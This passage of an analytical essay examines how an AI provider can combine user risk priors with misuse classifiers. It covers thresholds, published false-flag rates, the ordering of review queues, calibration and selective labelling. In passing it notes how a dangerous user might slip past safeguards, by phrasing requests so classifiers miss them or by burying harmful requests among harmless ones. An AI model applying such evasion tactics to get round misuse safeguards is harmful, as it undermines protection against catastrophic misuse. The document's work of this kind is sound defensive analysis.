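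They found the best waiting time with stochastic dynamic programming, which chooses each action by weighing its immediate cost against expected future costs. The resulting policy is hard to apply in many real settings, so they also analysed a simpler "myopic" one, a term that usually means a rule that minimises the current period's expected cost and ignores later costs. In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one. It also did better than a Bayes policy and "m-strike" policies (which wait for a set number of alarms), both of which are common in practice. A follow-up, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), considered the waiting time together with the detector's settings, since a company can reduce false alarms through either.

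Whether a provider should wait before suspending a flagged user depends on the size of the possible harm, which is larger for catastrophic misuse than for most break-ins. Suppose a user who has just received a first flag has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous user has a 1% chance of getting the decisive help during one more day of access. Wrongly suspending an innocent user costs the equivalent of $100. Waiting a day saves at most that $100 and carries a 1 in 100,000 risk (1 in 1,000 times 1%) that the harm occurs, so the expected loss from waiting reaches $100 when the harm is $10 million. For a $50,000 theft, the expected loss is 50 cents, and the provider should wait. For a disaster that costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $100,000, and the provider should suspend the account at once even though the user is almost certainly innocent.

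These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true value of the one given as 1%. It would be far lower for a harm that requires weeks of follow-up questions than for one that requires a single answer.

A provider can, however, make separate decisions about the answer and the account. It can withhold a suspicious answer immediately, which does little harm to an innocent user, and wait for more evidence before it suspends anyone. The low precision of a single flag is a good argument against automatic bans, but a much weaker one against refusing one answer.

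### What published error rates imply

The published error rates of deployed classifiers are far above one in a million. Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, refused 0.05% of queries in live traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the launch safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, a less capable model answers instead. In tests by OpenAI (2026), GPT-6 Sol needlessly refused 3.6% of benign biology prompts, counting only the model's own refusals and not blocks by the classifiers around it.

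The table shows the formula's results for these rates, with a base rate of one in a million. The calculation makes the best-case assumption that every query, session or prompt from a dangerous user raises a flag. It also treats every flag in live traffic as false, which is nearly true when dangerous users are so rare.

| Safeguard | Rate of false flags | Likelihood ratio of one flag, at best | Chance that the flagged user is dangerous |
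|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Anthropic classifiers | 0.38% of queries | 263 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' final system | 0.05% of queries | 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Fable 5 at launch | 5% of sessions (upper limit) | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol's own refusals | 3.6% of benign biology test prompts | 28 | 1 in 36,000 |

The second row covers only a user's first query. If users send 100 queries a month and false flags are independent, a rate of 0.05% per query flags 4.9% of innocent users at least once. In the invented population that is 4.9 million people, and a flagged user's chance of being dangerous falls to about 1 in 49,000. At the earlier rate of 0.38%, almost a third of innocent users would be flagged at least once in a given month. Users see far fewer needless refusals with the newer system, but a single flag from it is still a poor reason to suspect a particular user.

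The rows are not a ranking. The Fable 5 figure covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, whereas Cunningham and colleagues tested their system on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Refusal rates also depend on the traffic. Two of their systems, set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries on production traffic.

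Providers also choose how many false flags to accept. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology flag showed little more than the topic of the question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. If the new classifier catches as much misuse as the old one, a flag is now six or seven times stronger evidence than before, though its absolute strength is unclear without the original fallback rate for biology. Greater capability is a reason to accept more false flags. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin of caution in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and its safeguards trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

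The definition of a false positive can greatly change how much a flag appears to mean. The audit in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* reports two false-positive rates for a single run of one detector, 11.70% when referrals to a human reviewer count as flags and 1.51% when only outright blocks do. With referrals included, the likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false-positive rate) is about 8. For outright blocks alone, recall is 0.80% and the ratio is about 0.5, so the detector was less likely to block an attack than a harmless message.

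A classifier can also judge content as intended and still flag an innocent user. Anthropic lists penetration testing and exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block, although security professionals do them every day. The 0.05% rate includes blocks on these professionals because it counts every refusal, while OpenAI's 3.6% leaves them out because it comes only from prompts labelled benign. On a separate set of dual-use biology prompts, GPT-6 Sol scored 98.0% for safe responses, and a refusal counts towards that score even when an honest virologist would have asked the same question.

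## How should a prior move the classifier's threshold, and what does that gain?

A provider that knows some users are more likely to be dangerous can require less evidence from the content before it acts on them, and more before it acts on everyone else. The size of the adjustment depends on the base rates and on how much harm results from missing a dangerous user or acting against a harmless one. We assume for now that the prior is accurate and that nobody tries to manipulate it. Both assumptions are optimistic, so the resulting gains are roughly the most a provider could expect.

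### The threshold rule

Once the provider has seen the content, it has an updated probability, P, that the user is dangerous. If it acts, it may be flagging an innocent user, and the expected cost is (1 − P) times the cost of a false flag. If it does nothing, it may be missing a dangerous user, and the expected cost is P times the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when the odds of danger, P ÷ (1 − P), exceed the cost of a false flag divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the content, which gives the rule:

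act when likelihood ratio > (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − prior) ÷ prior

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the same rule for deciding from noisy evidence whether something is present, such as a figure approaching in fog.

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag. For a user with a prior of one in a million, the provider should act only if the content's likelihood ratio exceeds 100, but for a user with a prior of 1 in 20,000, a ratio above 2 is enough. The threshold rises as dangerous users become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful relative to false flags. Landy describes airport baggage screeners as facing the same two opposing pressures, because bombs are very rare and missing one is disastrous.

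The "cost of a miss" is easy to get wrong. It is the difference between missing a dangerous user and catching the same user, so it includes only harm that a flag would have prevented. If the user could get an equally good answer from an open-weight model, a flag prevents little and the threshold should be higher, even if the harm is severe. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example of this mistake in a German credit dataset. The dataset's cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

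Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(likelihood ratio) > ln(cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a miss) + ln((1 − prior) ÷ prior)

The prior appears only in the last term, which is the same for everyone in a group, so it only moves the group's threshold up or down. If the classifier gives a virologist a higher score than a would-be poisoner in the same group, the prior cannot reverse their order. It only changes how users in different groups compare. In Landy's terms, priors and costs set the bias of a decision but don't change its discriminability (how well the evidence separates the two kinds of case).

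Many classifiers produce a probability instead of a likelihood ratio, and that probability already contains a prior, namely the share of harmful examples in the training data. Elkan proves a formula for replacing it with another. In odds, the calculation is short:

corrected odds = classifier's odds × (user's prior odds ÷ prior odds in the training data)

Suppose half the training examples came from dangerous users and the classifier gives a new user a 99% probability of being dangerous, which is odds of 99 to 1. If the user's prior is one in a million, the corrected probability is about 1 in 10,000. If the prior is 1 in 20,000, it is about 1 in 200. A provider can make this correction for any number of groups without retraining the classifier. But the correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that each group's innocent and dangerous users resemble their counterparts in the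 training data.

### Two groups and one budget

Suppose the provider can identify a riskier 1% of the invented population of 100 million users, and that this group includes half of the 100 dangerous users. The group has 1 million members, 50 of them dangerous, so its base rate is 1 in 20,000. That is 50 times the base rate of the whole population, a lift of 50. The other 99 million users include the remaining 50 dangerous ones, a base rate of about 1 in 2 million.

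Few providers could estimate the cost of a catastrophe, so suppose this one instead sets a false-flag budget, the maximum number of innocent users it is willing to flag. The budget is 0.1% of users, or about 100,000 people.

The calculation also needs a model of the classifier's scores. In the standard one, which Landy sets out, innocent users' scores follow a normal curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and dangerous users' scores follow an identical curve centred on d. A larger d means less overlap between the curves and a better classifier. The likelihood ratio of a score x is then e^(dx − d²/2), and solving for x gives the threshold:

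threshold = d/2 + ln(required likelihood ratio) ÷ d

The prior odds in the riskier group are 99 times those for everyone else, so the required likelihood ratios also differ by a factor of 99. This means the two thresholds differ by ln(99) ÷ d, or about 4.6 ÷ d, and the budget determines their actual values. The table gives the results for a weak classifier and a strong one, which is about as good as the earlier example that caught 95% of dangerous users.

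| | Weak classifier (d = 3) | Strong classifier (d = 4.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **One threshold for everyone** | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| Dangerous users caught (of 100) | 46 | 95 |
| **Threshold for the riskier group** | 1.72 | 2.16 |
| **Threshold for everyone else** | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| Caught in the riskier group (of 50) | 45 | 50 |
| Caught among everyone else (of 50) | 20 | 47 |
| Total caught (of 100) | 65 | 97 |
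| Innocent users flagged in the riskier group | 43,000 | 15,000 |
| Innocent users flagged among everyone else | 57,000 | 85,000 |

With the weak classifier, using the prior catches 19 more dangerous users without increasing total false flags. Under the single threshold of 3.09, a user in the riskier group who scored exactly at the threshold had about a 1 in 170 chance of being dangerous, while a user outside that group with the same score had about a 1 in 17,000 chance. The provider didn't flag users in the riskier group who scored slightly lower, even though they were far more likely to be dangerous than many of the people it did flag. Using two thresholds shifts flags from the lower-risk group to the riskier one until a user at the threshold in either group has the same chance of being dangerous, about 1 in 10,400.

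A provider that stops at that budget is declining to flag about 10,400 more innocent users to catch one more dangerous one. Intentionally or not, it is treating a missed dangerous user as at most about 10,400 times as bad as a false flag.

With the prior, the strong classifier catches only two more dangerous users, partly because a single threshold misses only five. The provider could instead use the prior to reduce false flags. It could catch the same 95 dangerous users while flagging about 42,000 innocent ones instead of 100,000. With the weak classifier, it could catch as many dangerous users as a single threshold does while flagging about 14,000 innocent ones. A budget of 100,000 false flags looks too generous for the strong classifier once it has the prior. The riskier group's threshold of 2.16 is closer to the average innocent score (0) than to the average dangerous one (4.7), so the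 provider would flag some people whose content is more typical of innocent users.

Using two thresholds also shifts false flags onto the riskier group. With the weak classifier, an innocent member of that group has a 4.3% chance of being flagged, compared with 0.1% under a single threshold. For everyone else, the chance falls to 0.06%. The average is the same, but a million people get a much worse service because of the group they are in.

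The riskier group would use up far more of the budget if it contained many penetration testers. If its innocent members scored one standard deviation higher than other innocent users, the weak classifier's threshold of 1.72 would flag about 236,000 of them instead of 43,000. Those flags alone would be more than twice the budget for the whole population. The example also depends on the far tail of the normal curve, which real scores are unlikely to follow closely.

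### Why weak classifiers gain more

The same calculation for a wider range of classifiers gives a clearer pattern. The false-flag budget is the same in every row.

| d | Caught with one threshold (of 100) | Caught with two thresholds (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the content gives no information) | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 19 |
| 2 | 14 | 39 |
| 3 | 46 | 65 |
| 4.7 | 95 | 97 |

In relative terms, the prior helps most when the content is uninformative. The best the provider can do then is flag 100,000 members of the riskier group at random, which catches 50 times as many dangerous users as flagging the same number at random from the whole population. As the classifier improves, its flags depend more on the content and less on the prior. The number of additional dangerous users caught is largest in the middle of the table, where the classifier is good enough to pick dangerous users out of the riskier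 group but not out of the whole population.

The thresholds also move further apart when the classifier is weak, because the gap between them is 4.6 ÷ d. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) explains this with the example of crossing a cluttered room. People walk more cautiously in the dark, although there are just as many obstacles as in the light and stepping on one hurts just as much. When the evidence is poor, it makes sense to rely more on what one already knew. The paper reports a similar pattern in an experiment where 75 people judged emotions in faces and the target emotion was uncommon. Participants who were worse at telling the faces apart were more reluctant to report the target, and those whose reluctance was closer to the mathematical optimum earned more points.

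People don't make this adjustment reliably, though. Landy cites evidence that they choose thresholds badly when one outcome is much more common than the other, and an AI provider's reviewers face a far greater imbalance than the participants in these experiments. It seems safer to compute the adjustment than to show reviewers an account's risk level and let them adjust for it using their own judgment.

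When the classifier is weak, much of the gain comes from giving up on dangerous users who look ordinary. At d = 2, the two thresholds catch 37 of the 50 dangerous users in the riskier group but only two or three of the 50 outside it, compared with seven in each under a single threshold. At d = 1, the threshold outside the riskier group is so high that the provider has in effect stopped screening 99% of its users. This is the best use of the budget if dangerous users stay in their groups, but it becomes a serious weakness if they can move out of the riskier one.

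A better classifier avoids this drawback because its gains don't depend on which group a dangerous user is in. Raising d from 3 to about 3.5 would catch the same 65 dangerous users with a single threshold, about 33 from each group. A provider that could choose would therefore have reason to prefer the better classifier, though the prior may be much cheaper to obtain, especially if the provider already holds the account data.

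### Counting the same evidence twice

The threshold rule holds only if the prior and the content are independent given the user's type. This means that among innocent users, those with a high prior are flagged no more often than those with a low one, and the same is true among dangerous users. Account age may come close to meeting this condition, but past flags from the same classifier, such as those of the hobbyist described earlier, don't meet it.

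Some biologists do legitimate work that resembles weapons research. Suppose that each month the classifier flags half of dangerous users and 0.1% of innocent ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 500. Suppose also that all the false flags fall on 200,000 such biologists, each of whom has a 50% chance of being flagged each month, and that dangerous users' flags are independent from month to month. The table compares the probability that a flagged user is dangerous with the probability a provider would calculate by treating each flag as new evidence.

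| Months in a row with a flag | Probability if the provider treats flags as independent | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 | 99% | 1 in 2,000 |

After three months, about 25,000 innocent biologists and 12 or 13 dangerous users have three flags each. The first flag shows that a user is one of the few people whom the classifier often flags. After that, innocent and dangerous users have the same 50% chance of another flag, so later flags have a likelihood ratio of 1. A provider that treated each flag as independent evidence would be almost certain that all of these users were dangerous.

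The correct calculation uses the likelihood ratio of a new flag among users with the same history. This requires measuring how often the classifier flags innocent users who already have a flag, which here is 50%, not 0.1%.

The same error can make a dangerous user look safe. Someone who has learned to phrase requests so that the classifier misses them will have both a clean record and a low score on the current request. A provider that treats these as independent evidence of safety is double-counting, because both result from the same classifier failure.

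Elkan describes a similar problem with naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that all pieces of evidence are independent within each class. They tend to give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases correctly. Elkan therefore suggests keeping the ranking and finding a workable threshold by experiment. This would not help the biologist, because the faulty calculation also gets the ranking wrong. For example, if another user has one flag and shares a payment card with a banned account, and the shared card has an independent likelihood ratio of 100, that user has about a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous. The faulty calculation would rank the biologist with two flags higher, at 1 in 5.

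A provider can also count the prior twice if it forgets that the prior has already moved the threshold. In the example with the weak classifier, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 700 outside the riskier group but only about 21 inside it, where the threshold is lower. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* finds the same effect among forensic examiners who decide whether two patterns match. If they lower their threshold because most suspects are guilty, a match becomes weaker evidence and innocent suspects face a greater risk.

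Under the old single threshold, a flag had a likelihood ratio of 464. A reviewer at the AI provider who applied that figure to a flagged member of the riskier group would estimate a 1 in 44 chance that the user is dangerous, when the true chance is about 1 in 950. The reviewer needs to see the score or the combined probability, because a flag is no longer equally strong evidence for every account.

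### Ordering a review queue

Human reviewers can check only a limited number of accounts, so a provider may need a ranking more than a threshold. If it can review each account once, and every review takes the same effort, it should review accounts in order from the highest combined odds to the lowest. In the two-group example with the weak classifier, the first roughly 100,000 accounts in that ranking are the ones above the two thresholds, so they include the same 65 dangerous users.

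A result in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) seems to contradict this. Press assumed that a population contains one wrongdoer and that the authorities know each person's exact probability of being that wrongdoer. The authorities screen people one at a time, choosing at random according to fixed probabilities, and may pick the same person again. Under these assumptions, screening people in proportion to their risk finds the wrongdoer no faster, on average, than ignoring risk.

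The proof is short. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the wrongdoer and qᵢ the probability that any given screening picks that person. If i is the wrongdoer, the search takes 1 ÷ qᵢ screenings on average. Averaging over everyone who might be the wrongdoer gives:

expected number of screenings = sum of pᵢ ÷ qᵢ

With N people and uniform screening, every qᵢ is 1 ÷ N, and the sum is N. With screening in proportion to risk, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the sum is again N. Proportional screening finds a high-risk wrongdoer quickly, but it screens the same innocent high-risk people so often that a low-risk wrongdoer takes far longer to find, which exactly cancels the gain.

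The values of qᵢ are best when moving a little screening from one person to another can't shorten the expected search. A small increase in qᵢ shortens the search at a rate of pᵢ ÷ qᵢ², so this rate must be the same for everyone at the optimum. That makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Someone with 100 times the risk of another person should get ten times as many screenings.

Suppose reviewers search the invented population for one particular dangerous user, who is equally likely to be in either group. They use only the prior to guide the search and recognise the user on sight. The last two rows give the results when they never review the same account twice.

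| How reviewers choose accounts | Average reviews if the user is in the riskier group | Average reviews if the user is elsewhere | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly, with repeats | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| In proportion to risk, with repeats | 2 million | 198 million | 100 million |
| By the square root of risk, with repeats | 11 million | 109 million | 60 million |
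| In random order, no repeats | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Riskier group first, no repeats | 0.5 million | 50.5 million | 25.5 million |

Press's rule gives the best result when repeats are possible, with 9% of reviews going to the riskier group. But remembering who has already been reviewed does better, even with no prior. Press's result therefore mainly shows how much is lost without memory. Press had airport checkpoints in mind, which can select the same traveller again on every trip. *Optimal random search for a single hidden target* (Snider, 2010) derives the square-root rule for searches in general and gives a different reason for doing without memory: a searcher who may overlook the target has no reason to avoid places already checked.

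In *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) compared 16 versions of the problem, varying whether the searcher can put people in order, always recognises the target, can pick the same person again and remembers earlier inspections. With perfect recognition, the square-root rule is optimal only when selection is random and people return to the pool without a record. Searching in order of risk is faster. If inspectors sometimes fail to recognise the target, the best random rule uses the square root of the ratio of risk to the chance of recognition, so at equal risk, people who are harder to judge get more inspections.

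An AI provider can list its accounts and record which ones reviewers have cleared, so its situation is much closer to the ordered search. But these records go out of date. A reviewer who clears an account in January hasn't seen what its owner asks in June, and by then somebody else may own it. The provider must therefore review some accounts more than once, but it can decide when a clearance expires, which is not possible at Press's checkpoints.

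Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, raises a more basic objection to Press's measure of success, which is that minimising the average time to find a terrorist makes sense only if the terrorist keeps coming back. Someone who plans to blow up a plane will take a bomb through the checkpoint only once. The aim should then be to minimise the chance that the attacker escapes that one check, and the best plan is to screen the people with the highest priors until capacity runs out.

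Meng illustrates the difference with 880 passengers and enough staff to screen 220 of them. Forty passengers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the terrorist, 200 have a 1 in 400 chance and the remaining 640 have a 1 in 6,400 chance. The terrorist has a 75% chance of escaping under uniform screening, 33.75% under the square-root rule and 15% if staff screen the highest-risk passengers first. The gap is wider in the invented population of AI users, which includes 100 dangerous users. If reviewers choose 1 million accounts using only the prior and examine each once, they would find all 50 dangerous users in the riskier group by starting with that group. They would find about 25 dangerous users by screening in proportion to risk, about five under the square-root rule and one under uniform screening.

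When the target has to pass many checks, the advantage of concentrating on high-risk people shrinks. Meng shows that the plan with the lowest chance of escape then approaches uniform screening, though an accurate prior still has some value. In the airport example, the best plan's chance of escape is at most about a third of that under uniform screening, however many checks there are. For an AI provider, the number of checks is how many times reviewers could look at an account before its owner has the decisive help. A user who needs a single exploit may pass only one check, which favours reviewing accounts strictly in order of risk. The provider can spread its reviews more widely when a user needs months of laboratory advice and so passes many checks.

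These results all assume that the population contains exactly one target and that the probabilities are exact. Hoogstrate and Klaassen leave the case of an unknown number of targets to future research, but an AI provider faces that case and also has an unreliable prior.

They also add a correction for people inspectors see more often. If frequent flyers pass a checkpoint ten times as often as other travellers with the same risk, inspectors should be a tenth as likely to stop them on each trip, so that everyone with the same risk gets the same number of inspections. An AI provider that picks individual requests for review could likewise check a smaller share of a heavy user's requests. But the correction assumes that any inspection of a dangerous person reveals that they are dangerous. A reviewer who opens one harmless request from a dangerous user learns almost nothing, and by sending thousands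 of harmless requests, that user would make a reviewer less likely to open one of the few harmful ones.

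## Can a prior be calibrated when almost no dangerous user has been identified?

The thresholds and review orders in the previous section used assumed base rates, such as 1 dangerous user in 20,000 for the riskier group. A real provider would have to estimate these rates, and it may have confirmed few dangerous users or none.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. A prior of one in a million is calibrated if about one in a million of the users who receive it turn out to be dangerous. If a provider gave this prior to everyone in the invented population of 100 million, it would have to identify about 100 dangerous users to confirm it. If it gave the prior to only 1 million users, it would expect to find one dangerous user, but even with a correct prior and perfect detection, it would find none 37% of the time.

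Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is little help when dangerous users are so rare. Nobody can observe a single user's probability, so researchers sort predictions into bins and compare the predicted probability in each bin with the observed rate, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains for models that screen content. They then average the gaps. If one user in a million is dangerous, a provider that gave every user a probability of zero would have an error of one in a million, which looks almost perfect.

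### Scores that rank well but state the wrong probability

Measures of ranking can't show whether a prior is calibrated, because dividing every user's estimated probability by 1,000 would leave the users in the same order. The most common such measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random innocent one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

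A ranking is enough to order a review queue, but a provider that weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false flag also needs the probability that a user is dangerous. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection by using Calibrated Probabilities* (Correa Bahnsen et al., 2014) makes this point about banks that use expected cost to decide which transactions to stop.

Training often distorts the probabilities. A model that sees one fraud among thousands of genuine payments may learn to call everything genuine, so developers often discard most of the genuine examples. This is called undersampling, and it makes fraud look far more common than it is. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, analysed the distortion and how to correct it. If p is the model's probability and β is the share of innocent examples that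 the developer kept, then:

corrected probability = βp ÷ (βp − p + 1)

This correction multiplies the model's odds by β. It is the special case of Elkan's correction in which the full dataset has the same base rate as the population the model will score.

Suppose, optimistically, that a provider has identified all 100 dangerous users in the invented population. It trains a model on them and on 10,000 randomly chosen innocent users, so β is about 1 in 10,000. The model gives a new user an 80% probability of being dangerous, or odds of 4 to 1. The corrected odds are 4 to 10,000, or a probability of about 1 in 2,500. The uncorrected probability would be 2,000 times too high, although the model might have ranked every user correctly.

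Another common repair is Platt's scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the observed outcomes. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps et al., 2024) shows that this method may fail on undersampled data unless it would also have worked on a model trained on all the data, and recommends a more flexible curve. Fitting either curve requires confirmed dangerous users at a range of scores, which an AI provider doesn't have.

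### When the new base rate is unknown

Elkan's correction requires the base rate in the new population. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, shows how to estimate it from unlabelled cases. The method starts with the training set's base rate as its estimate and corrects each new case's probability using the current estimate. It then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate and repeats the calculation until the estimate settles.

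The method worked well in tests, but these covered only base rates between 10% and 90%. On artificial data with a true rate of 10%, it estimated 14.7%. That error of 4.7 percentage points hardly matters if one case in ten is positive, but it is 47,000 times a base rate of one in a million.

An older method, which they used for comparison, shows why very low rates are hard to estimate. It estimates the rate from the share of cases that the classifier flags. The classifier from the earlier example, which flags 95% of dangerous users and 0.1% of innocent ones, flags about 100,000 innocent users and 95 dangerous ones. The provider has to infer from those extra 95 flags that there are 100 dangerous users. If it thinks the false-positive rate is 0.099% instead of 0.1%, it will estimate about 1,150 dangerous users, and if it thinks the rate is 0.101%, the estimate will be negative.

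Saerens and colleagues also mention the min-max rule, which avoids estimating the base rate by assuming the least favourable one. With the strong classifier from the previous section and a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, that rate is about 23%. The provider would then flag roughly a quarter of its innocent users, or 26 million people, so it still has to make some judgement about how rare dangerous users are.

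Like Elkan's correction, all of these methods assume that only the base rate has changed. Saerens and colleagues point out that this holds if developers choose training examples by class alone. The assumption fails if developers choose examples by their features, for instance by taking only the dangerous users whom a classifier has caught.

### What a clean record can show

If detection is perfect, a provider that finds no dangerous users among n randomly chosen verified users can put an upper bound on the share who are dangerous, but can't show that all are safe. If that share is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which says that after no events in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 ÷ n.

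If 10,000 verified users show no misuse, the upper bound on their misuse rate is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the assumed population rate of one in a million. Even if verified users were 100 times as dangerous as the population, the provider would have a 37% chance of seeing no misuse among 10,000 of them. To show that verified users are no worse than average, the provider would need about 3 million of them with no misuse, and to show that they are ten times safer, it would need about 30 million.

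These numbers assume that the provider would recognise every dangerous user. If it would recognise only one in ten, it needs ten times as many users for the same bound. Drug researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied, and for how long. The length of observation matters for AI users too, because someone who has been harmless for a month may be planning something harmful for next year.

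The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug regulators' use of the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. A provider that used 3 in 10,000 as its prior for verified users would treat them as 300 times more dangerous than strangers because it had checked only 10,000 verified users.

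A Bayesian estimate avoids this problem by starting with a belief about the rate. Suppose the provider's initial belief carries the same weight as having seen one dangerous user among a million. After 10,000 clean verified users, its estimate falls from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1.01 million. The new estimate is reasonable, but it comes almost entirely from the initial belief.

Showing that one group is more dangerous than another takes far fewer cases than estimating how many dangerous users there are. Suppose a provider has confirmed five dangerous users, and three of them belong to a group that makes up 1% of all users. The 95% confidence interval for the group's share of dangerous users is about 15% to 95%, so the group's base rate is about 15 to 95 times the population's. The provider still doesn't know the total number of dangerous users, but it has good evidence that the group is riskier.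 This holds only if the way the provider found the five didn't depend on which group they belong to.

### Three ways the labels mislead

That condition rarely holds, because providers investigate the users they already suspect. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happens in a system modelled on one in daily use. A classifier ranks transactions by risk, and investigators phone the cardholders at the top of the list. Their findings become training labels. Any other transaction stays unlabelled until the customer disputes it. If nobody does so within a certain time, such as a month, the system records it as genuine.

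A card fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder miss enters the training data as an honest payment. Statisticians call such data selectively labelled. AI providers have a worse version of this problem because they have no equivalent of the cardholder, who receives a statement and has a reason to complain. If a provider doesn't notice that someone has obtained dangerous advice, it labels that user as innocent in its training data.

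Selective labels also arise in financial auditing and social media moderation, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024). *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) mentions a model for recognising cybercrime whose developers found their training examples by keyword search. A model trained that way has little chance to learn about crimes described without those keywords.

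Checking the flagged cases more carefully doesn't fix this, because it can't reveal the cases that were missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines how errors in AI-assigned labels distort later statistical estimates. In an audit of LinkedIn job postings, missed cases accounted for 91% of the distortion (90% interval, 58% to 99%). The paper notes that auditors commonly check only the flagged records.

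Selective labels reinforce themselves when flags feed into the prior used to choose whom to investigate. Suppose the invented population consists of two equal groups, each with 50 dangerous users. The provider arbitrarily reviews 6 million accounts in group A and 4 million in group B, choosing at random within each group, and reviewers recognise every dangerous user they review. They will find about six in A and four in B. If the provider then divides next year's reviews in the same proportion, it will find about six and four again, which seems to confirm that A is riskier.

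The provider can avoid the mistake by dividing discoveries by reviews, which gives one in a million for both groups. But if it reviews the apparently riskier group first, as the previous section recommended for accurate priors, all 10 million reviews go to group A and the provider never gets new evidence about group B. Lowering the classifier's threshold for group A would have a similar effect, because it produces more flags there even if both groups behave identically. Treating those flags as new evidence is a form of the double counting described earlier.

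Because there are so few labeled cases of catastrophic misuse, a provider may train its prior on something more common, such as spam or payment fraud. Suppose one user in a million is dangerous, and the prior flags 1% of accounts that include half of all spammers. The provider might assume that the flagged accounts also include half of all dangerous users, which would make 1 in 20,000 of them dangerous. But if people planning an attack are no more common there than elsewhere, the true rate is still one in a million, and the prior overstates it fiftyfold. If they are careful people with genuine payment cards, the rate could be lower still. More spam data would not show which of these rates is correct.

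Content classifiers also lose accuracy when the target changes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier built to recognise harmful text. It flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and 9% of harmless cases. It caught only 54% of attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, with a 10% false-positive rate, so the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from about 9 to about 5. A prior calibrated on spammers and applied to would-be bioterrorists has to transfer across a much larger change in target.

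### What random reviews and planted accounts can measure

A provider can break the feedback loop by giving every account some chance of review. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when the choice of cases to review depends on a risk score, averaging the reviewed cases gives a biased answer, no matter how many are reviewed. In its example, the bias approaches a quarter of the scale as reviews of low-scoring cases become rarer. The standard remedy is to weight each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a provider reviews one in 1,000 accounts outside the riskier group, each dangerous user found there counts as 1,000.

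This removes the bias but leaves the estimate very uncertain. In the two-group example from the previous section, the 99 million people outside the riskier group include 50 dangerous users. Reviewing one in 1,000 of these people takes 99,000 reviews. About 95% of the time, the provider finds nobody and estimates that there are no dangerous users outside the group. In most other cases it finds one and estimates 1,000. These estimates would average out to the correct number over many audits, but the provider runs only one. Reviewing 3 million accounts at ten minutes each would take about 265 people a full year, and they would probably find only one or two dangerous users. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, even a pilot audit of 400 records that contained four misses was too small to support a conclusion.

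Random reviews are much better at measuring common behaviour. With 10,000 reviews, a provider could measure a 1% rate of ordinary policy violations to within about 0.2 percentage points. It can also estimate the false-positive rate in any large group without reviewing anyone, because nearly all the members are innocent and the group's flag rate is therefore almost equal to its false-positive rate.

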